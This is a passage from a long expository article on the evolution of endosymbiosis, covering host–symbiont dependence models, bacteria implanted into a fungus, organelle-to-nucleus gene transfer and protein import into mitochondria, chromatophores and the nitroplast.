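The modellers assume that endosymbionts outnumber hosts and multiply faster. More endosymbiont mutants than host mutants therefore arise in any period, so endosymbiont traits change faster. When only obligacy can evolve, the endosymbiont becomes fully dependent first, and the host's obligacy then stays at the level it has reached.

This happens because fₛ is zero at full dependence, so adding the second and third equations leaves only the pairs' growth term. That term must also be zero, so pairs are exactly at their carrying capacity. Free hosts then settle at their own carrying capacity, whatever their obligacy, so selection no longer favours one host over another. If the two species had the same growth rate and carrying capacity, neither would have this head start.

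Athreya and colleagues call this an instance of the Red King effect. The name plays on the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Evolving quickly is an advantage between enemies, because a predator that evolves too slowly falls behind its prey (University of Washington, *In mutually beneficial relationship, slowest-evolving species gains upper hand*, 2002). But Bergstrom and Lachmann found in *The Red King effect* (2003) that when species benefit each other, the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share of the benefits.

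The logic resembles bargaining. Suppose that each species can be generous or hold back, and that being generous to a partner that holds back is still better than getting nothing from the partnership. The species that adapts faster becomes generous first, and the slower one then does best by continuing to hold back.

The name fits the new model only in part. The faster partner commits itself first, but it also gains more. With Kₚ at 250, the fully dependent endosymbiont has 1,250 free-living members and 250 in pairs, compared with 200 when it lived alone. The host has 100 free-living members and 250 in pairs, compared with 100 alone. In Law and Dieckmann's model, by contrast, the victim became dependent and was worse off for it. Zachar and Boza describe another case in which evolving faster helps. Under the Black Queen hypothesis, microbes that leak a useful substance benefit if they stop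 making it while their neighbours continue. The fastest-evolving species stops first, and the last one still making the substance bears the burden of supplying everyone.

Once the endosymbiont is fully dependent, how the host evolves depends on what happens inside pairs. In the model so far, a pair that separated always released one living host and one living endosymbiont. Athreya and colleagues also tried a version in which either partner could die inside the pair, leaving the other free. Dependence then increased only if it was already above a certain level, but once the endosymbiont became fully dependent, the host did too. When partners in a pair could instead produce free-living offspring, dependence rose easily at first, but the host later evolved back to complete independence. Both versions assumed that these events happened at equal rates for host and endosymbiont, which Athreya and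 colleagues say is almost certainly unrealistic. Nobody has measured these rates well enough to predict the outcome in a real partnership.

### Putting bacteria into a fungus

*Rhizopus microsporus* is a fungus that grows as branching threads and reproduces through spores. Some strains contain a bacterium, *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, and do not normally form spores without it. According to Hernandez-Gonzalez, Arechiga-Carvajal and colleagues (2026), in *Endosymbiotic interactions in the fungal kingdom*, proteins that the bacterium releases into the fungus are essential for triggering spore formation. This dependence ties the fungus's reproduction to the bacterium, though not absolutely. *Light restores sporulation in Rhizopus microsporus cured of its endosymbionts* reports that light can bring back spore formation after the bacteria are gone.

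Other strains carry no bacteria and form spores without them. In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) used such a strain to start a new partnership. They softened the fungus's cell wall with enzymes and injected up to about 30 bacteria through a microscopic hollow tip.

The researchers first tried *E. coli*. It multiplied quickly in dense clumps, the fungus built walls around them, and no bacteria reached the spores. *M. rhizoxinica* spread through the fungal threads without setting off this defence, and a few spores carried it. The bacteria glowed green, so a sorting machine could pick out those spores. The researchers grew new fungi from them, collected the next spores and sorted again, for ten rounds.

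At the start, only 0.01% of spores carried bacteria, and 6.3% of those germinated, compared with 63% of spores without bacteria. By the tenth round, 75% of the carriers germinated, about the same share as among spores without bacteria. The researchers measured the partnership's success by multiplying the share of spores with bacteria by the share of those that germinated. This figure rose from 0.0006% to an average of 14%, and to 25.3% in the best line.

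To find out which partner had changed, the researchers separated the fungus and bacteria from the best line and paired each with an ancestral partner. The evolved fungus with ancestral bacteria had a germination rate of 88%, compared with 39% for the ancestral pair. The evolved bacteria with the ancestral fungus reached 66%, but with only three samples of each pairing, this improvement was not statistically significant. Sequencing gave a consistent result, with nine common mutations in the fungus across four lines and none in the bacteria.

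The host therefore adapted first, although the model would lead us to expect the endosymbiont to do so because its population is larger and grows faster. Giger and colleagues suggest that the fungus may evolve unusually fast because its cells contain many nuclei, each of which can acquire its own mutations when copied.

The experiment does not test whether dependence comes before joint reproduction, because the researchers selected for inheritance themselves. But it does show that inheritance without dependence did not last once they stopped sorting. In the ancestral partnership, the share of spores carrying bacteria fell below one in 100,000 within a single round. The evolved partnership lasted four to five rounds. Spores without bacteria still did well and gradually took over. In nature, the bacterium might benefit the fungus by making a toxin that protects it from predators, and it did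 make this toxin in all ten lines.

*Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium reveals a shift from antagonism* (Gassler, Giger and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up in which researchers injected the same strain with *Ralstonia pickettii*, a mostly free-living bacterium that could not enter the fungus unaided. At first, between 2.8% and 11.1% of spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 52% in fungi that had never received any. The researchers repeated the sorting for five rounds in lines from three separate injections, and continued one line to twenty rounds. In that line, germination improved and the spores tolerated about twice as many bacteria. The fungus also relaxed its defences, with 868 genes behaving differently from normal in round 20, down from 1,777 in round 10.

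Gassler and colleagues describe this as a shift towards commensalism, in which one partner benefits and the other is not harmed. That description may be too favorable, because after twenty rounds the fungus took 112 minutes to double in size, compared with 98 minutes without bacteria.

The harm was clearer when the researchers stored spores without food. After 28 days, 18 of 192 spores from round 2 still germinated, and the bacteria had disappeared from them. From round 20, only 1 of 288 spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 93 of 288 without. Most of the round-20 fungi that germinated during the test still contained bacteria. The earlier fungi seem to have been able to survive starvation by getting rid of their bacteria, and the later ones seem to have lost some of that ability. If so, selection for inheritance of the bacteria had begun to tie the fungus's survival to that of an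 endosymbiont that brought it no measured benefit.

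## How genes are lost from the endosymbiont or moved to the nucleus

In Giger and colleagues' experiment the host adapted first, but endosymbionts tend to change a great deal over millions of years of vertical transmission because their genomes shrink. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) describes some with 200 or fewer protein-coding genes.

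An endosymbiont can lose a gene because the host supplies what the gene used to provide. If the host provides an amino acid, for example, an endosymbiont that can no longer make it grows as well as before. Natural selection then stops removing mutations that damage the genes for making that amino acid, and those genes decay. Other genes decay because they are of no use inside a host cell.

In a replacement, the endosymbiont still needs the protein, but a different gene now encodes it. That gene may be the host's own or one the host picked up from another bacterium. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* counts at least 17 separate cases in which a single nuclear gene replaced a set of mitochondrial genes that help finish making cytochrome c, a protein used in respiration.

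In a transfer, the endosymbiont's own gene survives as a copy in the host's nucleus, and the original disappears.

Whether a lineage replaces a gene or transfers it depends partly on what the host already has. Transfer RNAs are small molecules that bring amino acids to the ribosome. Sloan, Warren and colleagues (2018), in *Cytonuclear integration and coevolution*, know of no case in which a working transfer RNA gene moved from an organelle to the nucleus. Mitochondria that lost these genes generally import the transfer RNAs the host already had. The host had no equivalent of the mitochondrion's respiratory machinery, and most of the respiratory genes that left the mitochondrion moved to the nucleus.

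A nuclear gene for a mitochondrial protein did not necessarily come from the mitochondrion's bacterial ancestor, and the proteins made from transferred genes do not always return to the organelle. According to *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*, about 4,500 nuclear genes in the plant *Arabidopsis*, 18% of the total, came from the plastid's ancestor, and many of their proteins now work outside the plastid.

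### Where the chromatophore's genes went

*Paulinella chromatophora* is an amoeba that lives by photosynthesis. It contains two green compartments called chromatophores, which descend from a cyanobacterium that entered its ancestors 90 to 140 million years ago. The plastids of plants come from a separate, much older merger. Because the chromatophore is much younger, biologists can trace its missing genes more reliably than those of mitochondria.

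Sørensen and colleagues report that chromatophores have lost about two thirds of their original coding capacity and now have around 870 protein-coding genes. The ancestor must therefore have had roughly 2,600, so about 1,700 have been lost. Only about 60 genes in the amoeba's nucleus come from the chromatophore's ancestor. If each corresponds to a different lost gene, the amoeba has kept about 3.5% of what the chromatophore lost.

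Another 170 or so nuclear genes came from other bacteria. Even if each one replaced a different chromatophore gene, almost 1,500 lost genes would remain unaccounted for. Researchers also found hundreds of host-made proteins inside the chromatophore, most of them encoded by genes that had never belonged to any bacterium the amoeba took in. Some of these proteins replace lost functions and others add new ones. The rest of the lost genes were presumably never replaced.

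These figures are rough, since a transferred gene can duplicate in the nucleus or change beyond recognition. But some genes clearly moved and kept their original functions. Two of them encode small parts of photosystem I, a protein complex that captures light. Researchers gave the cells radioactive building material and blocked either the host's type of ribosome or the bacterial type. They found that the host's ribosomes make both proteins, which then enter the chromatophore and join parts made there.

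The 170 genes from other bacteria are relevant to a debate about mitochondria. Sloan and colleagues describe the "shopping bag" model, in which a host collects useful genes from a series of bacterial partners before one becomes permanent. This might explain why Bernabeu and colleagues traced almost as many early eukaryotic proteins to Myxococcota as to Alphaproteobacteria. Critics reply that family trees of such old genes are unreliable, and that bacteria often swap genes, so the mitochondrial ancestor may already have carried genes from several bacterial groups when it arrived. *Paulinella* shows that a host can use genes from several bacteria to support one organelle, but not that the first eukaryotes did so.

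### The steps of a transfer

A transfer begins when DNA escapes from an organelle. *Intercompartmental Piecewise Gene Transfer* (Szafranski, 2017) lists several events that can release it, including stress, the fusion or division of organelles, and autophagy, in which a cell digests its own worn-out parts. DNA may rarely escape in a cell with only one organelle of a given kind, because the cell needs that organelle intact. Sloan and colleagues report that species with more organelles per cell have more organelle DNA in their nuclei. *Paulinella* has only two chromatophores, so their DNA may rarely have escaped, which could be one reason it has so few transferred genes.

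The escaped DNA then has to enter the nucleus and become part of a chromosome. This seems to happen mostly when the cell repairs a break in its nuclear DNA and joins a stray fragment into the gap. The fragment may contain only part of a gene, or it may be very long; one insertion in *Arabidopsis* is 620,000 letters long and includes a whole mitochondrial genome. Biologists call inserted pieces of mtDNA NUMTs, short for nuclear mitochondrial DNA. Most do nothing useful, some do harm, and the nucleus eventually loses nearly all of them.

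An inserted gene needs a promoter to work in the nucleus. This is a stretch of DNA where the cell's machinery starts to read the gene. If the gene's protein is to return to the organelle, it usually needs a targeting signal, an extra piece at its start that directs it there. A gene may land beside suitable sequences by chance, but more often, according to *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*, later rearrangements of the chromosome bring the gene and a promoter together.

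The nucleus may also misread the gene. In the mitochondria of insects and other invertebrates, the DNA letters TGA stand for an amino acid, but in the nucleus they mean "stop", so a gene containing them would produce a shortened protein. Many plant mitochondria cut sections out of their RNA copies and change individual letters before using them, which the nucleus does not do for these genes. Sometimes, though, a mitochondrion turns a corrected RNA copy back into DNA and inserts it into its own genome, which makes the gene much easier to move. Sloan and colleagues cite two studies of flowering plants in which this correction came before the transfer.

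Once the nuclear copy works, the cell has two versions of the gene, and it may keep both for tens of millions of years. If the nuclear version breaks first, the transfer fails and has to start again. If the organelle's version breaks and disappears, the transfer is complete.

In some plants, only part of a gene has moved to the nucleus. Szafranski describes *rpl2*, a gene for a protein in the mitochondrial ribosome. In an ancestor of a large group of flowering plants, one end of the gene reached the nucleus. A mutation then probably shortened the mitochondrial version to the other end, so the cell had to make the protein in two pieces, one from each genome. In legumes and lettuce, the second piece of the gene has also moved to the nucleus. In maize, the whole gene is in the nucleus.

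Most insertions of organelle DNA into the nucleus never become working genes. *Evolutionary persistence of a highly prevalent multicopy mitochondrial-derived nuclear insertion* reports a fruit fly with 12 copies of the mitochondrial genome clustered in its nuclear DNA. Mutations have disrupted genes in all 12 copies, and four copies have lost some genes.

### How often DNA reaches the nucleus

In 1990, Thorsness and Fox published the first measurement of how often DNA escapes from mitochondria to the nucleus, using baker's yeast. They took a gene that yeast needs to make uracil, a component of RNA, and put it on a small ring of DNA in the mitochondria of cells that had no working copy in the nucleus. These cells could grow without added uracil only if the ring escaped into the nucleus. *Molecular Poltergeists* explains that the gene carried its own promoter and could work without joining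 a chromosome, so the experiment measured how often DNA reached the nucleus, not how often it was inserted into a chromosome. The rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ per cell per generation, or one cell in 50,000.

In a population of a million yeast cells, we would therefore expect 20 escapes of DNA from mitochondria to the nucleus in every generation. BioNumbers' *Rate of DNA transfer from mitochondria to nucleus*, a database entry on the experiment, notes that transfer in the other direction is apparently at least 100,000 times slower. At that rate, we would expect at most one such transfer every 5,000 generations in the same population.

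Genes can escape readily from a functioning mitochondrial chromosome as well as from an artificial ring, where escape might be easier. Thorsness and Fox (1993), in *Nuclear Mutations in Saccharomyces Cerevisiae That Affect the Escape of DNA*, inserted a different gene into such a chromosome, and it reached the nucleus together with pieces of the surrounding mtDNA.

Two groups measured how often DNA moves to the nucleus from tobacco chloroplasts, the plastids that carry out photosynthesis. In one study, *Direct measurement of the transfer rate of chloroplast DNA into the nucleus*, Huang, Ayliffe and Timmis (2003) gave chloroplasts a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin that works only in the nucleus. They used pollen from these plants to fertilise ordinary ones. Tobacco seedlings normally get their chloroplasts from the mother, so a seedling could inherit resistance from its father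 only if the gene had moved to the nucleus. Among about 250,000 seedlings, 16 had inherited resistance, each through a separate transfer, which is a rate of roughly one in 16,000 pollen grains.

Stegemann and colleagues, also in 2003, looked for resistance in leaf tissue and found 12 transfers among some 60 million cells. This rate of one in five million, which *Nuclear Integrants of Organellar DNA Contribute to Genome Structure and Evolution* gives for body cells, is about 300 times lower than the rate in pollen. Szafranski offers a possible explanation for such a difference. Where offspring inherit their organelles from the mother, the father's organelles break down and may release their DNA. He was writing about sperm mitochondria, but the same could be true of chloroplasts in pollen.

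All these experiments underestimate how often DNA moves to the nucleus, because they detect only fragments that contain the chosen gene. *Nuclear Integrants* adds that mild heat or cold can make these transfers more frequent, so there is no single natural rate.

### Mitochondrial DNA in human chromosomes

Human mitochondrial DNA is still entering the nucleus. *Nuclear-embedded mitochondrial DNA sequences in 66,083 human genomes* (Wei, Schon and colleagues, 2022) found 1,637 different NUMTs, which are pieces of mitochondrial DNA inserted into the nuclear genome. More than 99% of people had at least one, and one person in eight had an ultra-rare one. *ANOMALY*, which describes software for finding NUMTs, gives the average in that study as 4.7 per person. That average evidently excludes the old insertions that nearly everyone shares, since *Liberties of the genome* reports 766 NUMTs in the reference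 genome, the standard sequence researchers use for comparison.

A new heritable insertion of mitochondrial DNA into the nuclear genome appears in about one in 4,000 births, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Mitochondrial DNA can transfer into nuclear genome*, a news report on research by Wei and colleagues. *The genomic landscape of polymorphic human nuclear mitochondrial insertions* gave an earlier estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per germ cell. Each child comes from two germ cells, so this equals one in 100,000 births, a rate 25 times lower. The human rate is therefore less certain than the fact that insertion continues.

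Insertions also happen in body cells, where children cannot inherit them. *Somatic nuclear mitochondrial DNA insertions are prevalent in the human brain* reports that these insertions are common in brain tissue and build up over time in cultured connective-tissue cells. *Frequent somatic transfer of mitochondrial DNA into the nuclear genome* found 12 insertions in 587 cancers. Assuming 1,000 cell generations since the fertilised egg, the rate is 12 ÷ (587 × 1,000), or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per cell per generation. This matches the yeast rate only by coincidence, because the yeast rate is for escape alone and the cancer rate depends on a guessed number of generations.

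DNA from human mitochondria reaches the nucleus all the time, but gene functions no longer move with it. Szafranski notes that biologists have found fairly recent functional transfers in protists and land plants, but not in animals or fungi.

### Why the traffic runs one way

A human cell has one nucleus but thousands of mitochondria, each with several copies of mtDNA, according to *Mitochondrial Genome Variants and Nuclear Mitochondrial DNA Segments in 7331 Individuals*. If one mitochondrion breaks open and releases its DNA, the cell can survive the loss without much harm. If the nucleus broke open, the cell would probably die and leave no descendants to inherit any transferred DNA.

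Wei and colleagues looked for nuclear DNA in human mitochondrial DNA and found no evidence of it. Technology Networks' *Mitochondrial DNA Is Working Its Way Into the Human Genome* reports that they attribute this to the difference in copy numbers and to the two membranes around the mitochondrion, which DNA has difficulty crossing. Over longer periods, some DNA does get in. Sloan and colleagues note that the mitochondria of many species have acquired genes from the nucleus or from foreign sources.

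Ford Doolittle argued in 1998 that this difference in opportunity could fill the nucleus with bacterial genes even if the transfers brought no benefit. He called the process a gene-transfer ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Almost every insertion fails, but DNA keeps arriving in the nucleus, and occasionally an inserted gene starts to work and makes another gene redundant. The older gene may then decay, and hardly any DNA travels the other way to reverse the change. In Doolittle's argument, the redundant gene can even be one of the host's own, so a bacterial gene may take over a job that the bacterium never did for the cell.

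Suppose a gene works equally well in the organelle and the nucleus, and moves to the nucleus at rate k and back at rate r. In the long run, the chance of finding it in the nucleus is k/(k + r). If k is 100,000 times r, as with escaping DNA in yeast, that chance is 99.999%. Even if both moves are extremely rare, the long-run chance is the same, but it takes longer to reach. Real genes do not work equally well in both places, which is partly why some have stayed in the organelle.

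Mutation may also favor moving genes to the nucleus. Most organelle genomes come from one parent and rarely recombine, so they behave like an asexual population. If every surviving copy has by chance acquired a harmful mutation, recombination is too rare to restore a genome without one, and the damage accumulates. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet, which is distinct from Doolittle's. Nuclear genes escape Muller's ratchet because sexual reproduction reshuffles them in every generation.

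Many biologists have therefore concluded that genes moved to the nucleus for protection. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* rejects this argument, which its authors once accepted. A cell using an intact mitochondrial copy of a gene grows as fast as one using an intact nuclear copy, so selection favors neither. Over many generations the mitochondrial copies may break more often, which makes transfers more likely, but no cell gained an advantage by moving the gene.

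Organelle genes do not always mutate faster than nuclear ones. Sloan and colleagues report that mitochondrial genes mutate much faster than nuclear genes in most animals, but much more slowly in land plants. Yet most animals have kept almost the same 13 protein-coding mitochondrial genes for hundreds of millions of years, while many flowering plants are still losing mitochondrial genes or transferring them to the nucleus. We would expect the opposite if mutation were the main reason genes leave organelles today. This evidence is not decisive, because the genes left in animal mitochondria may be the hardest to move.

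### Bursts of transfer

Mitochondrial gene transfers have come in bursts separated by long pauses, whereas a steady ratchet would produce them at a steady rate. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* proposes a "burst-upon-drift" model to explain this pattern. Drift is random change in how common a gene variant is, and it matters most in small populations.

The model starts with a cell that has working copies of a gene in both the mitochondrion and the nucleus, and it assumes that the nuclear copy works slightly worse. In a large population, selection removes cells that rely on the nuclear copy alone. A transfer can succeed if relying on the nuclear copy reduces fitness very little, the population is small, and mitochondrial genes are mutating quickly. Mutation then keeps producing cells in which only the nuclear copy works, and drift can spread their descendants through the population before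 selection removes them.

A standard formula in population genetics shows why size matters so much. Suppose one cell in a population of N relies on the nuclear copy and has a disadvantage of s. If each cell has a single copy of its genes, the chance that its descendants eventually replace all the others is about

(e²ˢ − 1) / (e²ᴺˢ − 1)

With a disadvantage of 0.1% (s = 0.001) and a population of 100, the chance is 0.9%. A harmless variant would have a 1% chance, so selection has little effect. With a population of 10,000, the chance falls to about four in a trillion.

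Several transfers that would have failed before could therefore succeed while a population is small. When the population grows again, selection improves the nuclear copies, for example by favouring a better targeting signal, but by then the mitochondrial originals are gone. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* suggests that this happened to the ancestors of a group of protists that includes the malaria parasite. Many of their mitochondrial genes moved to the nucleus, including all those for the mitochondrial ribosomal proteins that the group still uses, and the genes for the ribosome's RNA broke into fragments.

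The model explains why transfers cluster and why related lineages can differ so much, but it is hard to test because it relies on small populations and high mutation rates that no longer exist. The malaria parasite's mitochondria, for example, now mutate slowly. The model's explanation is that they recovered after the crisis, but we would see the same slow mutation if there had never been a crisis. The clusters are also less certain than they look, since species with intermediate numbers of genes may have died out.

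### Did the host take over?

"Takeover" is a reasonable description of the outcome, since the host gained control of the bacterium by acquiring its genes. But it can explain the transfers only if cells in which a gene had moved left more descendants than cells in which it had not.

The best evidence for such an advantage is that the cell has less DNA to copy. A gene of 1,500 letters takes up three million letters in 2,000 copies of mtDNA, but only 3,000 in the two copies of a typical nucleus. However, the cell then has to use resources to deliver the protein to the organelle, and it uses more if it needs a lot of the protein. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* cites a comparison that fits this trade-off. Judging by a living alphaproteobacterium, cells make the most use of the genes that stayed in the mitochondrion, less of those that moved to the nucleus, and the least of those that were lost.

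Szafranski adds that the organelle's copy usually disappears soon after a transfer, which suggests to him that selection favours the change. This evidence is weaker, because Sloan and colleagues describe cases in which both copies lasted for tens of millions of years, and rapid mutation could remove the organelle's copy quickly without selection.

*Mitochondrial genomes revisited* finds no measurable benefit of transfer other than saving energy, and points out that nobody has explained how control by the nucleus would help a cell straight away. When researchers moved mitochondrial genes to the nucleus of yeast, some worked, but every resulting strain had defects. These experiments may exaggerate the harm, because a natural transfer can improve gradually while the old copy is still working. Still, they make it doubtful that a newly moved gene is usually an advantage.

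The movement of DNA to the nucleus also looks more like leakage than acquisition by the host. In yeast, more mitochondrial DNA escapes when mutations damage certain nuclear genes, so those genes normally limit the escape. Most of the DNA that arrives is useless. The *Paulinella* host has gained a great deal of control over its chromatophore while keeping very few of the chromatophore's genes, because its own genes and those of other bacteria now perform many of the functions needed.

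Sloan and colleagues doubt that Doolittle's ratchet explains everything, but they conclude that biologists cannot yet rule it out as the main explanation. The ratchet best explains the direction of the transfers, while energy savings and periods when populations were small may have affected which genes moved and when. The host's control would then result from the transfers rather than cause them.

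## Protein import, the genes that stayed, and whether the merger can be undone

A gene that has moved to the nucleus can still serve the mitochondrion only if its protein gets inside. The mitochondrion's bacterial ancestor had no ready way to import proteins. As Sørensen and colleagues explain in their review of protein import, bacteria have several kinds of machinery for moving proteins into and across their membranes, but these work in one direction and cannot simply run in reverse. The Sec machinery threads unfolded proteins out through the inner membrane, the Tat machinery carries folded ones out, and the BAM machinery fits barrel-shaped proteins into the outer membrane.

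Mitochondria import proteins through complexes called TOM, in the outer membrane, and TIM, in the inner one. Biologists disagree about how much of this machinery the bacterium supplied. Nieto-Panqueva, Rubalcava-Gracia and colleagues (2023), in *The constraints of allotopic expression*, think the bacterium probably already had the core of TOM and used it for export. Sørensen and colleagues report that nobody has found a bacterial ancestor for the protein that forms TOM's channel, and that later studies did not support a proposed link between TIM and bacterial amino acid transporters. Such old proteins may have changed beyond recognition, so the question may stay open. An earlier review, *Protein import into mitochondria* (2005), concluded that some parts came from the bacterium, some arose soon after it entered the host, and some appeared much later in particular lineages, which still seems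 a fair description.

### From the ribosome to the inner membrane

Cox2 is part of the last protein complex in the respiratory chain, the one that passes electrons to oxygen. In most species the mitochondrion makes its own Cox2, but in soybean the gene has moved to the nucleus. Nieto-Panqueva and colleagues describe how the soybean protein probably gets into the mitochondrion.

A ribosome in the cytosol, the fluid outside the nucleus and organelles, builds the protein with a targeting signal at its front end. These signals are usually 15 to 50 amino acids long and have no fixed sequence, but they tend to coil into a positively charged helix with one side that attracts water and one that repels it. Helper proteins called chaperones keep the new protein in a form that can still pass through a channel. TOM recognises the signal and moves the protein through the outer membrane.

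At the inner membrane, the protein enters a complex called TIM23. A motor that runs on ATP pulls the front of the protein into the matrix, the space inside the inner membrane, and an enzyme there cuts off the signal. A protein that works in the matrix then only has to fold. Cox2 belongs in the inner membrane, and two stretches of it have to cross that membrane. These stretches are hydrophobic, which means they avoid water and settle among a membrane's fatty molecules.

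TIM23 appears to handle one such stretch at a time. The first stretch in soybean Cox2 is only mildly hydrophobic, so it can pass through TIM23 into the matrix. The second is more hydrophobic, so TIM23 stops it halfway and releases it sideways into the membrane. Another protein, Oxa1, presumably then inserts the first stretch from the matrix side. Both ends of Cox2 finish in the space between the two membranes, as they do when the mitochondrion makes the protein. This series of steps is a proposal, but Nieto-Panqueva and colleagues consider it the only one that explains the final arrangement.

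Some proteins take other routes. For example, one family of carrier proteins enters the inner membrane through a separate complex, TIM22. Human mitochondria import most of their proteins, since nuclear genes encode 1,136 of them and mtDNA encodes 13, about 1% of the total.

### Where an endosymbiont becomes an organelle

Most biologists treat protein import as the line between an endosymbiont and an organelle, because of what the smaller partner would need to live alone. An endosymbiont that takes only small molecules from its host, such as sugars and amino acids, still makes all its own proteins, so in theory it could survive outside the host if someone supplied the right nutrients. An endosymbiont that has lost essential genes and uses the host's proteins instead could not survive this way, because no nutrient can replace a missing protein such as the enzyme that copies its DNA. Sørensen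 and colleagues call the first condition metabolic integration and the second genetic integration.

The chromatophore of *Paulinella*, a photosynthetic amoeba, counts as an organelle by this criterion, since it imports hundreds of proteins and needs many of them. Its import route has little in common with TOM and TIM. The proteins seem to pass through the Golgi apparatus, where the cell packs them into small membrane bubbles that then merge with the chromatophore's outer membrane. That membrane probably came from the host.

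Imported proteins shorter than about 90 amino acids have no obvious targeting signal. Those longer than 250 have a signal of about 200 amino acids, of which the cell usually removes only the first 50 or so. *The Paulinella chromatophore transit peptide part2 adopts a structural fold* (2025) reports that the remaining piece folds into a shape resembling a known family of enzymes. This shape suggests that, unlike most proteins imported into mitochondria, these proteins are already folded when they enter the chromatophore. How they cross its inner membrane is still unknown.

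A second recent organelle is UCYN-A, a cyanobacterium inside the single-celled marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*. It turns nitrogen gas into ammonia, which the alga can use. The two have evolved together for about 91 million years. UCYN-A has lost the genes for much of photosynthesis and for a central pathway of energy metabolism, and it lives on carbon compounds from the alga.

Coale, Loconte and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga*, showed that UCYN-A also imports the alga's proteins and renamed it the nitroplast. According to UC Santa Cruz (2024), Tyler Coale compared the proteins in isolated UCYN-A with those in the whole algal cell. More than 350 proteins encoded by the alga were more abundant in UCYN-A. Many of them fill gaps in its metabolism, including steps in making amino acids and nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. One helps start protein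 production and probably replaces a gene that UCYN-A has lost.

About 62% of these proteins have an extra piece at the tail end, which the cell apparently cuts off during import. A ribosome makes the tail last, so the protein has probably folded before anything can recognise the signal. This would be another independent solution to the import problem, different from those in mitochondria and *Paulinella*.

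Nobody has found a gene that moved from UCYN-A to the alga's nucleus. In *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont*, Suzuki, Kawachi and colleagues (2021) took this as a sign that the two were less closely joined than *Paulinella* and its chromatophore. The discovery of protein import three years later undermined that reasoning. As in *Paulinella*, the host can supply proteins from genes that did not come from the endosymbiont, so endosymbiotic gene transfer is not necessary for making an organelle.

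The nitroplast also makes it hard to separate organelles from endosymbionts by counting proteins. The American Society for Microbiology's *Beyond Endosymbiosis* (2024) counts an endosymbiont as an organelle once most of its proteins come from the host's genes. Suzuki and colleagues found 1,188 protein-coding genes in UCYN-A's genome. If each makes one protein, the 350 or so known imports are less than a quarter of the total. More imports may have escaped detection, but on present figures the nitroplast would not qualify as an organelle, even though *Beyond Endosymbiosis* calls it one.

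The review *Living together* also accepts the nitroplast as an organelle, which makes its host the first known eukaryote that fixes nitrogen. The evidence so far covers only one type of UCYN-A, called UCYN-A2. Kantor, Robicheau and colleagues (2024) note in *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* that biologists have proposed up to eight types and that only UCYN-A2 was available in culture.

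Rhizobia are a stronger objection to counting imported proteins. The legume *Medicago truncatula* has about 700 genes for short proteins that it sends to the bacteria in its roots. These proteins make the bacteria swell, copy their DNA repeatedly and lose the ability to reproduce. Yet the plant's seeds do not carry rhizobia, so each new plant takes them from the soil, where their relatives have kept all the genes they need. The plant controls the bacteria without replacing any of their genes, and Sørensen and colleagues do not count them as organelles.

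Other endosymbionts import very few proteins, as far as anyone knows. Researchers found only six host proteins concentrated in the nitrogen-fixing endosymbiont of the diatom *Epithemia clementina*, and it is unclear whether these cross the bacterium's own membranes. In *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled parasite of insects, researchers found seven in or around the endosymbiont, including some at the place where it divides. The counts are low partly because of the method's limits. In the *Epithemia* study, researchers detected only 6.5% of the proteins the nuclear genome is thought to encode.

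A single imported protein can matter if it replaces something essential. *Nardonella*, a bacterium that lives inside weevils, has only about 200 genes, and nearly all its metabolism serves to make tyrosine, which the insect needs for its hard outer layer. *Nardonella* has lost the gene for the last step. In the red palm weevil, researchers found two host enzymes that can perform this step inside the bacterium. If further work confirms that the enzymes enter the bacterium, a host protein finishes making tyrosine, the one product the weevil keeps *Nardonella* for.

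The mealybug *Planococcus citri* has one bacterium living inside another. The inner one, *Moranella*, has a cell wall but has lost some of the genes for making its components. The host makes an enzyme for this work, and researchers found it inside *Moranella*, five membranes away from where it was made. Sørensen and colleagues think such a difficult route is unlikely to exist for only one protein, and they expect researchers to find more proteins that use it.

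In one proposed sequence, import begins with host proteins that control the endosymbiont. Hosts often have small antimicrobial proteins that can already enter bacteria or act on their membranes. Later, a host protein that can do the same job as one of the endosymbiont's proteins happens to get inside, and the endosymbiont's gene for that protein can then decay. Once a general targeting signal evolves, hundreds of other proteins can acquire it and enter by the same route. Each stage resembles something in a living partnership, but nobody has followed one partnership through all of them.

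This sequence makes the boundary gradual. The most important test of dependence is whether the imported proteins do essential work that the endosymbiont can no longer do. By that test, *Nardonella* may have crossed the boundary with very few imported proteins, while the rhizobia in *Medicago* import hundreds and have not crossed it.

### Why some genes stayed

Human mtDNA encodes 13 of the 89 proteins used in oxidative phosphorylation, and nuclear genes encode the other 76. Explaining why those 13 genes stayed in the mitochondrion requires showing how they differ from the 76 in the nucleus.

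Some genes may have stayed in the mitochondrion because the cell cannot deliver their proteins from the cytosol. In 1986, von Heijne suggested that the host's existing transport system was the obstacle. Cells send many proteins to the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes, and recognise them by their hydrophobic stretches. A very hydrophobic mitochondrial protein made in the cytosol would therefore be sent there by mistake. If he is right, genes for the most hydrophobic proteins should stay in the mitochondrion, and proteins whose genes moved should have become less hydrophobic.

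Comparisons between species largely support this. According to *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, the best predictors of whether a gene stays are how hydrophobic its protein is and how central the protein is to its complex. Nieto-Panqueva and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Johnston and Williams for the same pattern. In the green alga *Chlamydomonas*, five genes that animals keep in their mtDNA are in the nucleus. One of them encodes the protein Atp6, which in the alga has lost its first membrane-crossing stretch. This loss probably makes the protein easier to import.

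In the amoeba *Acanthamoeba*, the gene for Cox1, one of the most hydrophobic mitochondrial proteins, has split in two. The part that moved to the nucleus encodes a hydrophilic tail of 36 amino acids, while all 12 membrane-crossing stretches are still encoded in the mitochondrion.

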